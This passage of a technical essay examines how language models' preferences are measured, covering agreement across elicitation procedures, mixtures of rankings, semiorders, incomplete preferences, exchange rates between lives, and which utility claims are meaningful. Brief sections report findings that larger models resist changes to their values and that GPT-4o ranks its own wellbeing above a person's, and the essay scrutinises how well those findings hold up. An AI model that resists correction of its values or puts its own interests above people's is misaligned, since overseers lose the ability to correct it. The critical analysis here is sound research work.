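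The profile of the model's values did not carry over reliably from one way of asking to another. Chetvergov and colleagues converted ratings, choices and free answers into scores for ten values, such as security, benevolence and power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The median rank correlation between profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. Two random orders of ten values would correlate at 0.43 or more about one time in ten.

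No configuration met the study's requirements for claiming that any two procedures gave the same profile, mainly because the scoring software detected a value in only 53% of the free answers. The study required 80% in each of its four sets of situations. Different scoring programs also disagreed about which value was most prominent in the same answer. Some of the apparent differences between procedures may therefore come from the scoring. Chetvergov and colleagues rightly treat a shared profile as unproven rather than disproved.

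One apparent reversal doesn't depend on the scoring software. In a situation about divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network, but chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included this advice. Even this may not be a true reversal, because the questions differed slightly. The model rated how similar a response was to its "own thoughts", but chose based on what it "would do or endorse".

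### Allowing a model not to choose

Agreement between procedures can also depend on whether the model is allowed to express no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, both by asking the model to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract and by inferring a ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

When both procedures forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when Mahajan and colleagues let the model answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. This suggests that forcing the model to choose when it had no firm view had hidden an order that the two procedures shared.

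When the models could decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. But many models declined so often that few choices were left from which to rank their values, so the low correlations may reflect a shortage of data more than a conflict between the rankings.

### One shared scale or several separate ones

If two procedures disagree, they don't share a scale, but each may still have a consistent scale of its own. Checking this requires a separate test of each procedure, and some procedures would pass whatever the answers were. Ford and colleagues asked for a single maximum price per item for each user, so any set of average answers to the price questions fits some set of dollar values. Only a comparison with the pair questions can reveal a problem with those answers. Answers to the pair questions can be inconsistent with one another, and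 the path test shows that they sometimes are, though usually by less than the two formats disagree.

The same distinction applies to utilities fitted to forced choices. They can accurately predict a model's other forced choices even if its ratings and prices rank outcomes differently, so a researcher who uses them only for such predictions doesn't need the procedures to agree. But claiming that a model values one outcome more than another, without naming a procedure, requires at least that the procedures' rankings agree. A claim about how much more also requires the gaps between outcomes to match.

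## If one ranking does not fit, what weaker description might?

No single utility function can represent choices that form a cycle, or choices that reverse when only the wording changes. A weaker description may still fit them. A model might switch between several rankings, miss small differences, have no preference between some options, or use a different ranking for each task.

### Several rankings in one chooser

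Suppose three members of a town council rank a library, a pool and a park:

- Ana: library, pool, park
- Ben: pool, park, library
- Carla: park, library, pool

Ana and Carla prefer the library to the pool, Ana and Ben prefer the pool to the park, and Ben and Carla prefer the park to the library. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ramon Llull described this problem in his thirteenth-century work on church elections, and the Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785.

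One chooser can produce the same cycle by switching between rankings, as the adviser who taught in three rooms did. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young propose that language models also switch between rankings. They argue that a model learns from millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from many annotators who may judge its replies by different standards.

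The researchers tested seven models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists, deciding which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, or which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, used four versions of each prompt, and sampled repeated answers.

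They first tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the answers by measuring how far the choices among every three items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 80%, this condition requires x to beat z at least 90% of the time, so a rate of 70% is a shortfall of 20 percentage points. Chance alone produces some shortfalls, so they simulated 1,000 datasets in which the probability of a choice depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases.

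The result held when they analysed each combination of prompt and order separately. The typical excess over chance ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

The labels could still explain some of this excess. In the published procedure, each pair keeps the same two random letters across all prompts and both orders. If a model favours some letters over others, it will lean towards one item in some pairs because of its letter rather than its content. Analysing prompts and orders separately wouldn't remove that effect.

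### What uneven noise can explain

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility function, however noisy, can explain the violations, because they take all random utility models to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. These models do satisfy it if every item's noise is independent and has the same distribution. But the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used can violate it, because each outcome has its own variance.

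Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The standard deviation is 0.1 for x and y but 10 for z, perhaps because the model interprets z very differently from one occasion to the next. The formula gives:

| Choice | Gap in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| y over z | 1 | 10.0 | 0.54 |
| x over z | 2 | 10.0 | 0.58 |

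Strong stochastic transitivity would require x to beat z almost every time. But x beats z only 58% of the time, even though the three means can be ranked.

A Thurstonian model with unequal variances must still satisfy *moderate stochastic transitivity*. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* defines it, if x beats y and y beats z, each with probability at least one half, then x must beat z with a probability greater than the smaller of those two, unless all three are equal. In the example, 0.58 is more than 0.54, so the condition holds.

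Moderate transitivity holds in general because each probability depends on the gap in means divided by the standard deviation of the difference. Let these ratios be a/c for x and y, and b/d for y and z. The gap between x and z is a + b, and the standard deviation of their difference is at most c + d. Their ratio is therefore at least (a + b)/(c + d), which lies between a/c and b/d. He and Natenzon (2023) proved that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of a broad class of models with this structure, in which a utility gap counts for less when two options are harder to compare.

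The violations are therefore evidence against the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstonian models with equal variances, but not necessarily against Mazeika and colleagues' model, which allows unequal variances. A majority cycle would be evidence against that model too, because in it the outcome with the higher mean always wins at least half the time. Chawla and colleagues give one example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In their tables, however, they report violations of strong transitivity and of the rule that odds multiply along a chain, and a model with unequal variances can violate both.

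### Fitting a mixture

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each choice, the language model in effect picks component k with probability π_k. It then tosses a coin with probability α_k, or otherwise follows that component's scores θ:

P(x beats y) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_k(x) − θ_k(y)))) ].

Suppose one component has a weight of 0.7 and scores x higher than y by 2, while the other has a weight of 0.3 and scores x lower than y by 1. If the model chooses by coin toss 10% of the time under either component, it chooses x 84% of the time under the first, 29% under the second, and 68% overall.

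The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if all five have equal weight. An asterisk marks fits that didn't converge reliably.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
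| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In nine of the 28 cases, the fit gave approximately one ranking. Yet the earlier test had shown excess violations of strong transitivity in all nine, including a large excess of 7.7 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. Several rankings can't explain these violations, but unequal noise or a preference for certain letters could. The values near 5 are also uncertain, because the method was less accurate on artificial data with five components.

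A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its components and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues reasonably call this structured confusion about a fact.

The paper tests prediction by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and comparing the mixture with a single Bradley–Terry model, with and without coin tosses. The mixture predicted at least as well in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The paper attributes the small gains to those two tasks having close to one ranking, but the table shows several rankings for five models on jokes and for four models on city populations. In those cases, the extra rankings did little to improve prediction.

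The gains that did appear are better evidence than the violations, since random letters can't help a mixture predict pairs it hasn't seen. But a mixture can also improve the fit when its components rank the items in the same order and differ only in spacing, because it replaces the logistic curve with a more flexible one. Chawla and colleagues didn't fit the Thurstonian model with unequal variances, which would need about 100 parameters for 50 items, while five components need about 250. Comparing the two models on the same held-out pairs would show whether explaining the data takes several rankings or only uneven noise.

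### Why an exact test of mixtures can fail

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a random utility model, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows for the version that covers more than two options. Each choice comes from drawing a component, adding random noise to each of its scores, and picking the option with the highest total. Choices that follow such a mixture exactly must therefore pass the general mixture test in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, but only 13 of that study's 60 sets of choices passed.

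Both results can be right. The moral-values study required a mixture to reproduce every probability almost exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested only whether a mixture predicts better than a single ranking. A mixture could predict better and still get some of the probabilities wrong.

They also fitted the mixture to answers pooled over four prompts and two orders, whereas each set in the moral-values study came from one prompt in one order. Pooling favours a mixture because a model could follow one firm ranking under each prompt, but a different one for each, and its pooled answers would fit a mixture perfectly even though it never switches rankings within a prompt. When the moral-values study averaged its 12 sets, four of its five models passed. Fitting a mixture to each prompt and order separately would show whether a model switches between the inferred rankings within a prompt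 or only between prompts.

People sometimes behave like a mixture of rankings too. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) reanalysed 26 people's choices between gambles. Four people violated even weak stochastic transitivity but were consistent with a random utility model. Ok and Tserenjigmid doubt that every such person is rational. They imagine a politician who fits a mixture of two rankings perfectly because he tosses a coin before expressing each opinion to decide whether to speak as a firm republican or a socialist.

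A mixture supports claims about how often a model ranks one option above another, but the choices may not reveal the rankings. If a model follows x, y, z half the time and z, y, x the other half, each option beats each of the others half the time. The same is true of an even split between y, x, z and z, x, y, so we can't tell from pairwise choices whether y is always or never in the middle. Chawla and colleagues obtain particular rankings only by assuming that each component follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

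Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking a model to rank three options at once, assuming it compares them the same way it does in pairs. With models that reason in writing, researchers could also check whether the reasoning shows which ranking the model is about to follow.

### Differences too small to notice

A chooser with only one ranking may lack an ordinary utility function if it doesn't notice small differences. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of such preferences. In its example, which *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) retells, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but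 prefers the first cup to the last.

Luce called this kind of preference relation a *semiorder*. In its simplest form, the chooser strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is the threshold for noticing a difference. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that strict preferences over a finite set have this form if and only if they meet three conditions:

- No option is preferred to itself.
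- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then for any option z, w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

A semiorder can rank options that the chooser can't distinguish directly. Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference of one cube but nothing smaller. The drinker then prefers the first cup to the 101st but doesn't prefer the second to the 101st, so the first must have a higher utility than the second.

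A semiorder also permits some comparisons of utility differences. If a model prefers a kayak to a parking fine but is indifferent between a bicycle and a horse, the kayak and the fine must be further apart in utility than the bicycle and the horse. This holds for every utility function that represents the semiorder with a threshold δ.

To look for a semiorder in a language model's choices, we need to decide when a preference is strict. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a rule from the mathematician Peter Fishburn, which discards any option whose choice probability is below a fixed fraction of the most popular option's. With a fraction of one third, x is strictly preferred to y when x is chosen over y more than 75% of the time. If choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the rule gives a semiorder for any fraction. Otherwise, researchers have to check the three conditions, and finding that they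 hold across many options and several fractions would support a semiorder.

GPT-4o's choice between a car and money would make a good test. It answered "A" in both orders when the amount was $3,000. Suppose it also did so at $4,000 and $5,000, and always chose more money over less. Then $5,000 ≻ $4,000 and $4,000 ≻ $3,000, so by the third condition the car must either lose to $5,000 or beat $3,000. It does neither, so no single threshold could explain the choices.

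### Preferences with gaps

GPT-4o would also choose this way if it had no settled ranking of the car and the money. We can represent such incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, where the model ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set agrees. Suppose the set has two functions that both favour more money, but one values the car at $2,000 and the other at $5,000. The model then prefers the car to $1,000 and prefers $10,000 to the car, but has no preference between the car and $3,000. Raising the offer to $4,000 doesn't change that, whereas a model that was exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000 would prefer any larger sum to the car.

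Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended this idea to gambles in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states the result for a finite or countable list of outcomes. There is a set U of utility functions such that

p ⪰ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average utility of gamble p. Such a set exists if and only if the preferences are transitive, rank every gamble at least as high as itself, and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. Completeness isn't required.

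The set is nearly unique. We can rescale each function, add a constant to it, or include weighted averages of the existing functions without changing which comparisons are unanimous.

With such a set, an exchange rate becomes a range, so the car is worth between $2,000 and $5,000. A claim that one utility gap is larger than another is meaningful if it holds for every function in the set. Leonetti also points out that a theory based on incomplete preferences can accommodate the classic reversals between choices and prices.

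A forced choice can't reveal incompleteness, because the model has to pick an option whether or not it can rank them. An even split could reflect incompleteness, indifference or a habit of picking one letter, and a consistent choice could come from an arbitrary rule for breaking deadlocks. Reading token probabilities doesn't solve this. In the moral-values study, the prompt required a number, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave more than 0.074% of the probability to answers such as "Both" or "Neither".

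Letting models decline to choose between options helps, but their answers are hard to interpret. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to abstract questions about values, the models used those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas, Gemma 3 4B answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still chose a side. "Depends" may mean that the model has no ranking, or only that the question leaves out information the model needs. A model that chooses a side may still lack a complete ranking. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when preference questions had no determinate answer, models made assumptions, such as completing a partial list alphabetically, and that offering an "uncertain" option stopped this only in some settings.

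The evidence would be stronger if a model declined to choose between the car and $3,000, still declined at $4,000, and reliably preferred $4,000 to $3,000. This would rule out exact indifference. It wouldn't quite prove incompleteness, because two sums of money are easier to compare than a car and a sum of money. A model with one utility function might respond to a small difference in utility when the comparison is easy but not when it is hard.

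### A utility function for each context

A model may have complete, transitive preferences in every context and still appear to have none if researchers pool its answers. Suppose it ranks the library, pool and park as Ana does when writing a news article, as Ben does in a school essay, and as Carla does in a Reddit post. Pooling equal numbers of answers from each produces the council's majority cycle. Separating them gives three ordinary rankings, each with its own utility function u_c, where c is the context:

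x ⪰_c y exactly when u_c(x) ≥ u_c(y).

This resembles a mixture, except that the researcher knows which ranking is in use. It supports the usual ordinal claims within a context, as well as claims across contexts, such as "the model ranks the library above the pool in every context tested". We can't compare the size of a utility gap in a news article with one in a Reddit post, because each context's utility function has its own unit. A claim about the model's average ranking depends on which contexts the researcher included and how often each appears.

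If contexts are defined too narrowly, the description fits anything. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that the formula for turning token scores into probabilities has the same form as a standard random utility model. So for any single prompt, some set of utilities reproduces the answer probabilities exactly, however erratic the model is. These utilities are informative only if they also predict answers to other prompts. In that paper's portfolio experiment, adding a third option changed the odds between the other two, so even the set of options might have to count as part of the context.

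Separate utilities would gain support if functions fitted to some choices in a context predicted new choices there better than one function fitted to all contexts. Trhlik and colleagues found differences between contexts that make this plausible, although the rankings they fitted to five contexts were similar overall. But separating contexts won't always produce a single scale within each one. Chawla and colleagues found excess violations of strong transitivity under every combination of prompt and order, and in the moral-values study 24 of the 60 sets had no ranking even though each came from a single prompt in a single order.

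## Which claims about a model's utilities are meaningful?

Even when one ranking fits a model's choices well, many published claims about the model's utilities require more information than a ranking provides. To test a claim, we check whether it stays true under every change to the fitted numbers that represents the choices equally well. The table lists the weakest scale on which each kind of claim passes this test, and another condition that must hold.

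| Claim | Scale it needs | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| "The model prefers x to y" | Ordinal | The order survives rewording and a change of task |
| "The gap between x and y is larger than the gap between z and w" | Interval | The spacing comes from evidence, not from an assumed noise curve |
| "x is twice as valuable as y" | Ratio, or interval with an agreed zero | Both values start from the same zero |
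| "Ten of x are worth one of y" | Ordinal if direct choices bracket the number, otherwise interval | The fitted curve is right between and beyond the tested quantities |
| "The model values itself more than a person" | Ordinal | Both receive the same amount of the same good |
| "Two models' values are converging" | Ordinal for rank correlations, interval for Pearson correlations | The utilities of both models are equally free of noise |
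| "This model cares about x more than that one does" | A unit that both models share | Fitted utilities don't supply one |

### Rankings, gaps and multiples

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o ranks lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. For equal numbers of lives, this is a claim about order, so stretching the scale cannot reverse it. The order could reverse if the question were reworded and the model answered differently.

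Gaps are more fragile, because cubing every utility keeps the ranking but can change which of two gaps is larger.

Some findings depend on utility gaps less obviously. To study whether models accept changes to their values, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes and described futures in which the model's preference between them had reversed. They then correlated the utility of each future with the size of the original gap. The correlation was lower in larger models, which they interpret as stronger opposition to changes in deeply held values. A new zero or unit wouldn't affect this result, but stretching the scale unevenly could, because it would change the relative sizes of the gaps.

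Saying that x is "twice as valuable" as y also requires a zero point. If "no change" is the zero and the model obeys expected utility, the claim means that a fair coin toss between x and no change is exactly as good as y for certain.

### How ten lives came to equal one

An exchange rate looks like a multiple, but it starts as a claim about order. For each country X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

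U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

where N is the number of lives saved. The intercept b_X is the utility of saving one life, since ln(1) = 0, and the slope a_X is how fast utility rises with the logarithm of the number. To find how many lives in country Y match a given number in country X, we set the two curves equal:

a_X ln(N_X) + b_X = a_Y ln(N_Y) + b_Y.

If both slopes equal a, this rearranges to

N_Y / N_X = exp((b_X − b_Y) / a).

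Moving the zero adds the same constant to both intercepts, and changing the unit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Neither change affects the rate, so the rate is meaningful on an interval scale.

The point of indifference is meaningful even if utilities are only ordinal. If one life in Japan and ten in the United States have the same utility, they still have the same utility after any increasing transformation. We can also locate this point from the model's direct choices, without estimating utilities. If a model saves one person in Japan over seven in the United States, but twelve in the United States over one in Japan, its point of indifference is between seven and twelve people in the United States for one in Japan.

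The curve matters when the quantities in the experiment are far apart. Suppose saving one American has a utility of 1, saving 100 has a utility of 2, and saving one Japanese person has a utility of 1.5. With a logarithmic curve, saving one Japanese person is worth the same as saving ten Americans. Cubing the utilities preserves their order but changes them to 1, 8 and 3.375, and a logarithmic curve then gives 4.8 Americans instead of ten. Both answers fit the ranking, which only shows that the rate lies between 1 and 100. Extrapolation is worse. If a model prefers saving one Japanese person to saving the largest number of Americans on the list, the curve still gives a rate, but no choice has tested it.

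Mazeika and colleagues used the more direct method in their experiment on delayed rewards. The models chose between $1,000 now and a later sum, from half to 30 times as large, at delays of one to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. This sum depends only on the order of the model's preferences, so it stays the same under any change to the utility scale that preserves that order. Calculating how much the model discounts value over time also requires knowing how utility depends on money. For example, if $4,000 in a year matches $1,000 now, the delay cuts the value to a quarter if utility is proportional to money, but only to a half if utility is the square root of money.

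Unequal slopes are also a problem because they make the rate depend on the quantity. Suppose two countries have the same intercept but slopes of 0.6 and 0.5. One life in the first country matches one in the second, but 1,000 lives in the first match about 4,000 in the second. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to produce a single figure. They correctly use the geometric mean when they average rates across models or goods. Rates of 10 and 1/10 have a geometric mean of 1, while their arithmetic mean is about 5 whichever good comes first.

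### Flat curves produce large rates

The slope is in the denominator of the exponent, so a small preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate if the model hardly responds to the number of people saved. Suppose the utility gap between saving one person in Japan and one in the United States is 0.23. If every utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the person in Japan 56% of the time. The table shows the exchange rate this preference implies at each of four slopes, and how often the model would save ten people over one in the same country.

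| Slope | American lives per Japanese life | Saves ten over one in the same country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 95% |

In the first row, the model that "trades ten American lives for one Japanese" is close to indifferent about everything in the experiment, including whether one person lives or ten. Its choices also hardly determine the exchange rate, because the chance of saving the one person in Japan falls only from 56% to 44% as the number of Americans rises from one to 100. An estimate of that chance from 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

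A model could have a flat curve and still always choose to save the larger group when both groups come from the same country. If an experiment uses ten countries and the same list of quantities for each, fewer than one pair in ten compares groups from the same country, so the cross-country pairs largely determine the slope. If the model's choices in those pairs depend only on the country, its curve will be flat.

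With a steeper curve, the same rate requires a much stronger preference. At a slope of 0.7, a rate of ten to one would require a gap of 1.6. With standard deviations of 1, the model would choose the favoured group 87% of the time at equal numbers. So the same rate can describe a strong bias in one model and almost none in another, and a published rate should come with its slope and the choice probability at equal numbers.

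Ajayi and colleagues varied outcomes in seven steps, but their results can't fill this gap because they left out categories whose outcomes could improve only in quantity. This removed 92 of the original outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues drop any good whose logarithmic curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. This limit doesn't prevent the problem, because a nearly flat curve fits utilities that barely change with quantity, so those goods can still pass. At the limit, a curve typically misses each utility by about 0.22. If these errors are independent and each curve is fitted to ten quantities, the gap between two curves has an error of about 0.1. That is enough to multiply or divide the rate by 2.7 when the slope is 0.1, but changes it by only about 15% when the slope is 0.7.

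Uncertainty about the slope has a lopsided effect on the rate. If the gap is 0.23 and the slope is between 0.07 and 0.13, the rate is between 6 and 27. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem well. It describes an agent whose utility depends on the tokens it keeps, units of environmental benefit, and the difference between its payoff and others'. Dividing the weight on environmental benefit by the weight on tokens gives the number of tokens one unit of environmental benefit is worth. As the weight on tokens approaches zero, this rate grows without limit. The paper therefore calculates the rate for each of many plausible sets of weights and reports the median.

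Because utility in that model is linear, the rate is also the same at every quantity. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor does not change the rate, so it does not depend on the arbitrary unit of utility.

### Reruns, newer models and the answer "equal"

An informal rerun with the released code gave an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life for GPT-4o. When each option also stated that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The same change reduced the rate for Christian lives per atheist life from 5.9 to 1.4. The model was originally asked which "implied state of the world" it preferred, so it may have been comparing two pieces of good news instead of deciding whom to save. The longer wording could have narrowed the gap between groups, made the model's preferences depend more strongly on the number of people, or both, and we can't tell which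 from the rates alone. Letting a model reason before it answers reportedly also brings the rates much closer to one.

Large rates do appear in some newer models. In another informal study with a similar method, GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but valued saving a white person only a twentieth as much as saving anyone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person an eighth as much as saving a Black person, while Grok 4 Fast was close to equal for all groups. Such rates may not measure only how a model values people. Among categories related to immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least, though these phrases describe largely the same people. At least part of that difference must come from the wording.

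The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models choose between people, companies or countries, for instance by naming the country whose growing influence they would welcome more. The dashboard builds on the work on exchange rates, but its options contain no quantities, so its results are rankings and not rates. It converts each Bradley–Terry score s into a chess-style rating, 1500 + 400 × s / ln(10). A lead of 400 points means that the model's odds of choosing the higher-rated option are ten to one. But the 1500 and the 400 are conventions, so an option rated 1800 isn't 1.2 times as valuable as one rated 1500.

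Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives equally across countries when it could answer that two options were equal, but ranked them by country when it had to pick one. They conclude that the original finding doesn't replicate when a model can express indifference.

Both results could come from the same nearly flat utilities. A model that picks one country 56% of the time may well answer "equal" when that option is offered, and the same slight preference gives a rate of ten to one when it isn't. But a model may also answer "equal" because its developer trained it to affirm that all lives matter equally. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny any preference between countries when asked outright. Offering "equal" when the numbers of people differ would help to separate these explanations. A model that values lives equally should save ten people over one, whatever their nationalities,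 whereas a model that is indifferent to quantity, or repeats a learned phrase, might still answer "equal".

A model can also give so many neutral answers that too few choices remain to calculate a rate. Versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas that Mahajan and colleagues posed.

### Dividing one utility by another

Trhlik and colleagues use "exchange rate" for a different quantity, the fitted utility of one outcome divided by that of another, ignoring signs. They computed this ratio in each of five deployment contexts and then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median result across pairs of outcomes averaged 2.47 over the five models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

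The ratio of two utilities depends on where zero is set. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1.5 when "no change" is 0, so the ratio is 2. If we subtract 1 from every utility, the two become 2 and 0.5 and the ratio becomes 4, although every predicted choice stays the same. To fix the zero, Trhlik and colleagues include "no change" among the outcomes and set its utility to zero in every context. Each ratio then compares two outcomes' differences from "no change", and ratios of differences are meaningful on an interval scale.

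It still depends on how well the study measures "no change", because an error there shifts every utility in that context. Ratios are especially unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If the second outcome's utility moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio halves, even though the utility has barely changed. This probably explains the extreme cases, such as the 5% of pairs for Mistral Small 4 whose ratios changed by a factor of more than 155. Ignoring signs can also hide a change that matters, because an outcome that goes from slightly worse than "no change" to better by the same amount keeps the same ratio.

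Some of the median shift would appear even if context had no effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates is always above the smallest. If random error moved each ratio by about 10%, the largest would typically exceed the smallest by a quarter. Error of that size can't explain a factor of 2.47, so the ratios probably vary with context.

We can infer little about rates between quantities from this variation. Suppose saving one life in Japan has a utility of 2.23 above no change, saving one in the United States has 2, and both curves have a slope of 0.1. The ratio of utilities is then 1.1, and the rate between quantities is ten to one. If another context raises the first utility to 2.46, the ratio rises to 1.2 but the rate rises to 100 to one. The two measures agree only when utility is proportional to quantity.

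The same distinction affects Trhlik and colleagues' result for money. When they divided the utility of a human life by that of $1 million or $100 million, the ratio varied by a median factor of 1.89. They take this to mean that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, but the calculation compares utilities, not amounts of money. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $100 million has 1.4, and utility grows with the logarithm of money. A life with a utility of 1.1 is then worth about $3 million. If its utility rises by a factor of 1.89, it is worth about $250 billion, far outside the range of the experiment.

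### Does GPT-4o value itself more than a person?

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain people. They assigned different numbers of quality-adjusted life years, a health economics measure in which one unit is a year in full health, to different recipients and calculated exchange rates as they did for lives.

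The claim that GPT-4o ranks a year for itself above a year for the American is ordinal, so it can be made without fitting a curve. But the order can change with the number of years if the curves have different slopes. Suppose utility is linear in the natural log of years, with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.3 for GPT-4o's own years, and an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5 for the American's. GPT-4o then ranks itself first at one year, but ranks the American first above about 12 years. The claim should therefore state the number of years, or say that the order is the same at every number tested.

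The claim is also about years of wellbeing, not existence. The paper's abstract refers to AIs that "value themselves over humans", which could suggest that GPT-4o would let a person die to avoid deletion. That conclusion would need evidence from a separate choice between those two outcomes. Nobody has said what a year in full health would be for a language model, so the two recipients may not be receiving the same good.

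How the recipient is described also affects the ranking. In an informal test, GPT-4o mini ranked years given to "you" well above the same years given to "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". If GPT-4o does the same, part of its apparent selfishness may come from reading "you" as a person.

### Does one model care more than another?

Because each model's utilities have their own unit, a larger gap for one model doesn't show that it cares more.

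Putting both models' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which outcomes are set to 0 and 1. For example, two models might have the following utilities.

| Outcome | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | 0 | 0 |
| Kayak | 5 | 4 |
| Apartment | 8 | 5 |
| Cure for a disease | 10 | 10 |

If we set the fine to 0 and the cure to 1, the kayak scores 0.5 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, so the first model's preference for it seems stronger. If we set the apartment to 1 instead of the cure, the scores are 0.63 and 0.8, and the second model's preference seems stronger. Economists have the same problem when they compare two people's utilities.

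We can compare models' preferences in units that exist outside the models, such as points of return. In the portfolio experiment from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the log-odds of a choice change by θ₁ for each additional point of expected return and by θ₂ for each additional unit of risk. Risk aversion is −θ₂/θ₁, the amount of return that makes up for one unit of risk. Suppose one model has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −0.01, and another has θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = −0.001. The first responds ten times as strongly to both return and risk, but both models have a risk aversion of 0.01 because the factor of ten cancels in the ratio.

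The rates at which models trade one quantity for another can be compared across models for the same reason. If one model would give up 100 tokens for a unit of environmental benefit and another would give up only 50, the first values the environment more *relative to tokens*. It may care more about the environment or less about tokens, and no choice between the two goods can show which.

Two models' rankings can also be compared, because order needs no common unit. It would be meaningful to say that GPT-5.5 ranks Canada above France and Grok 4.3 ranks them the other way round. But a higher rating for Canada from GPT-5.5 than from Grok 4.3 would not show that GPT-5.5 has a stronger preference for Canada, even though the Center for AI Safety puts all its ratings on a scale centred on 1500.

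### Are models' values converging?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely. They call this utility convergence, and suggest that it comes from overlapping training data. Their main measure is the cosine similarity between two lists of utilities, u and v, over the same outcomes:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / √(Σ uᵢ² × Σ vᵢ²).

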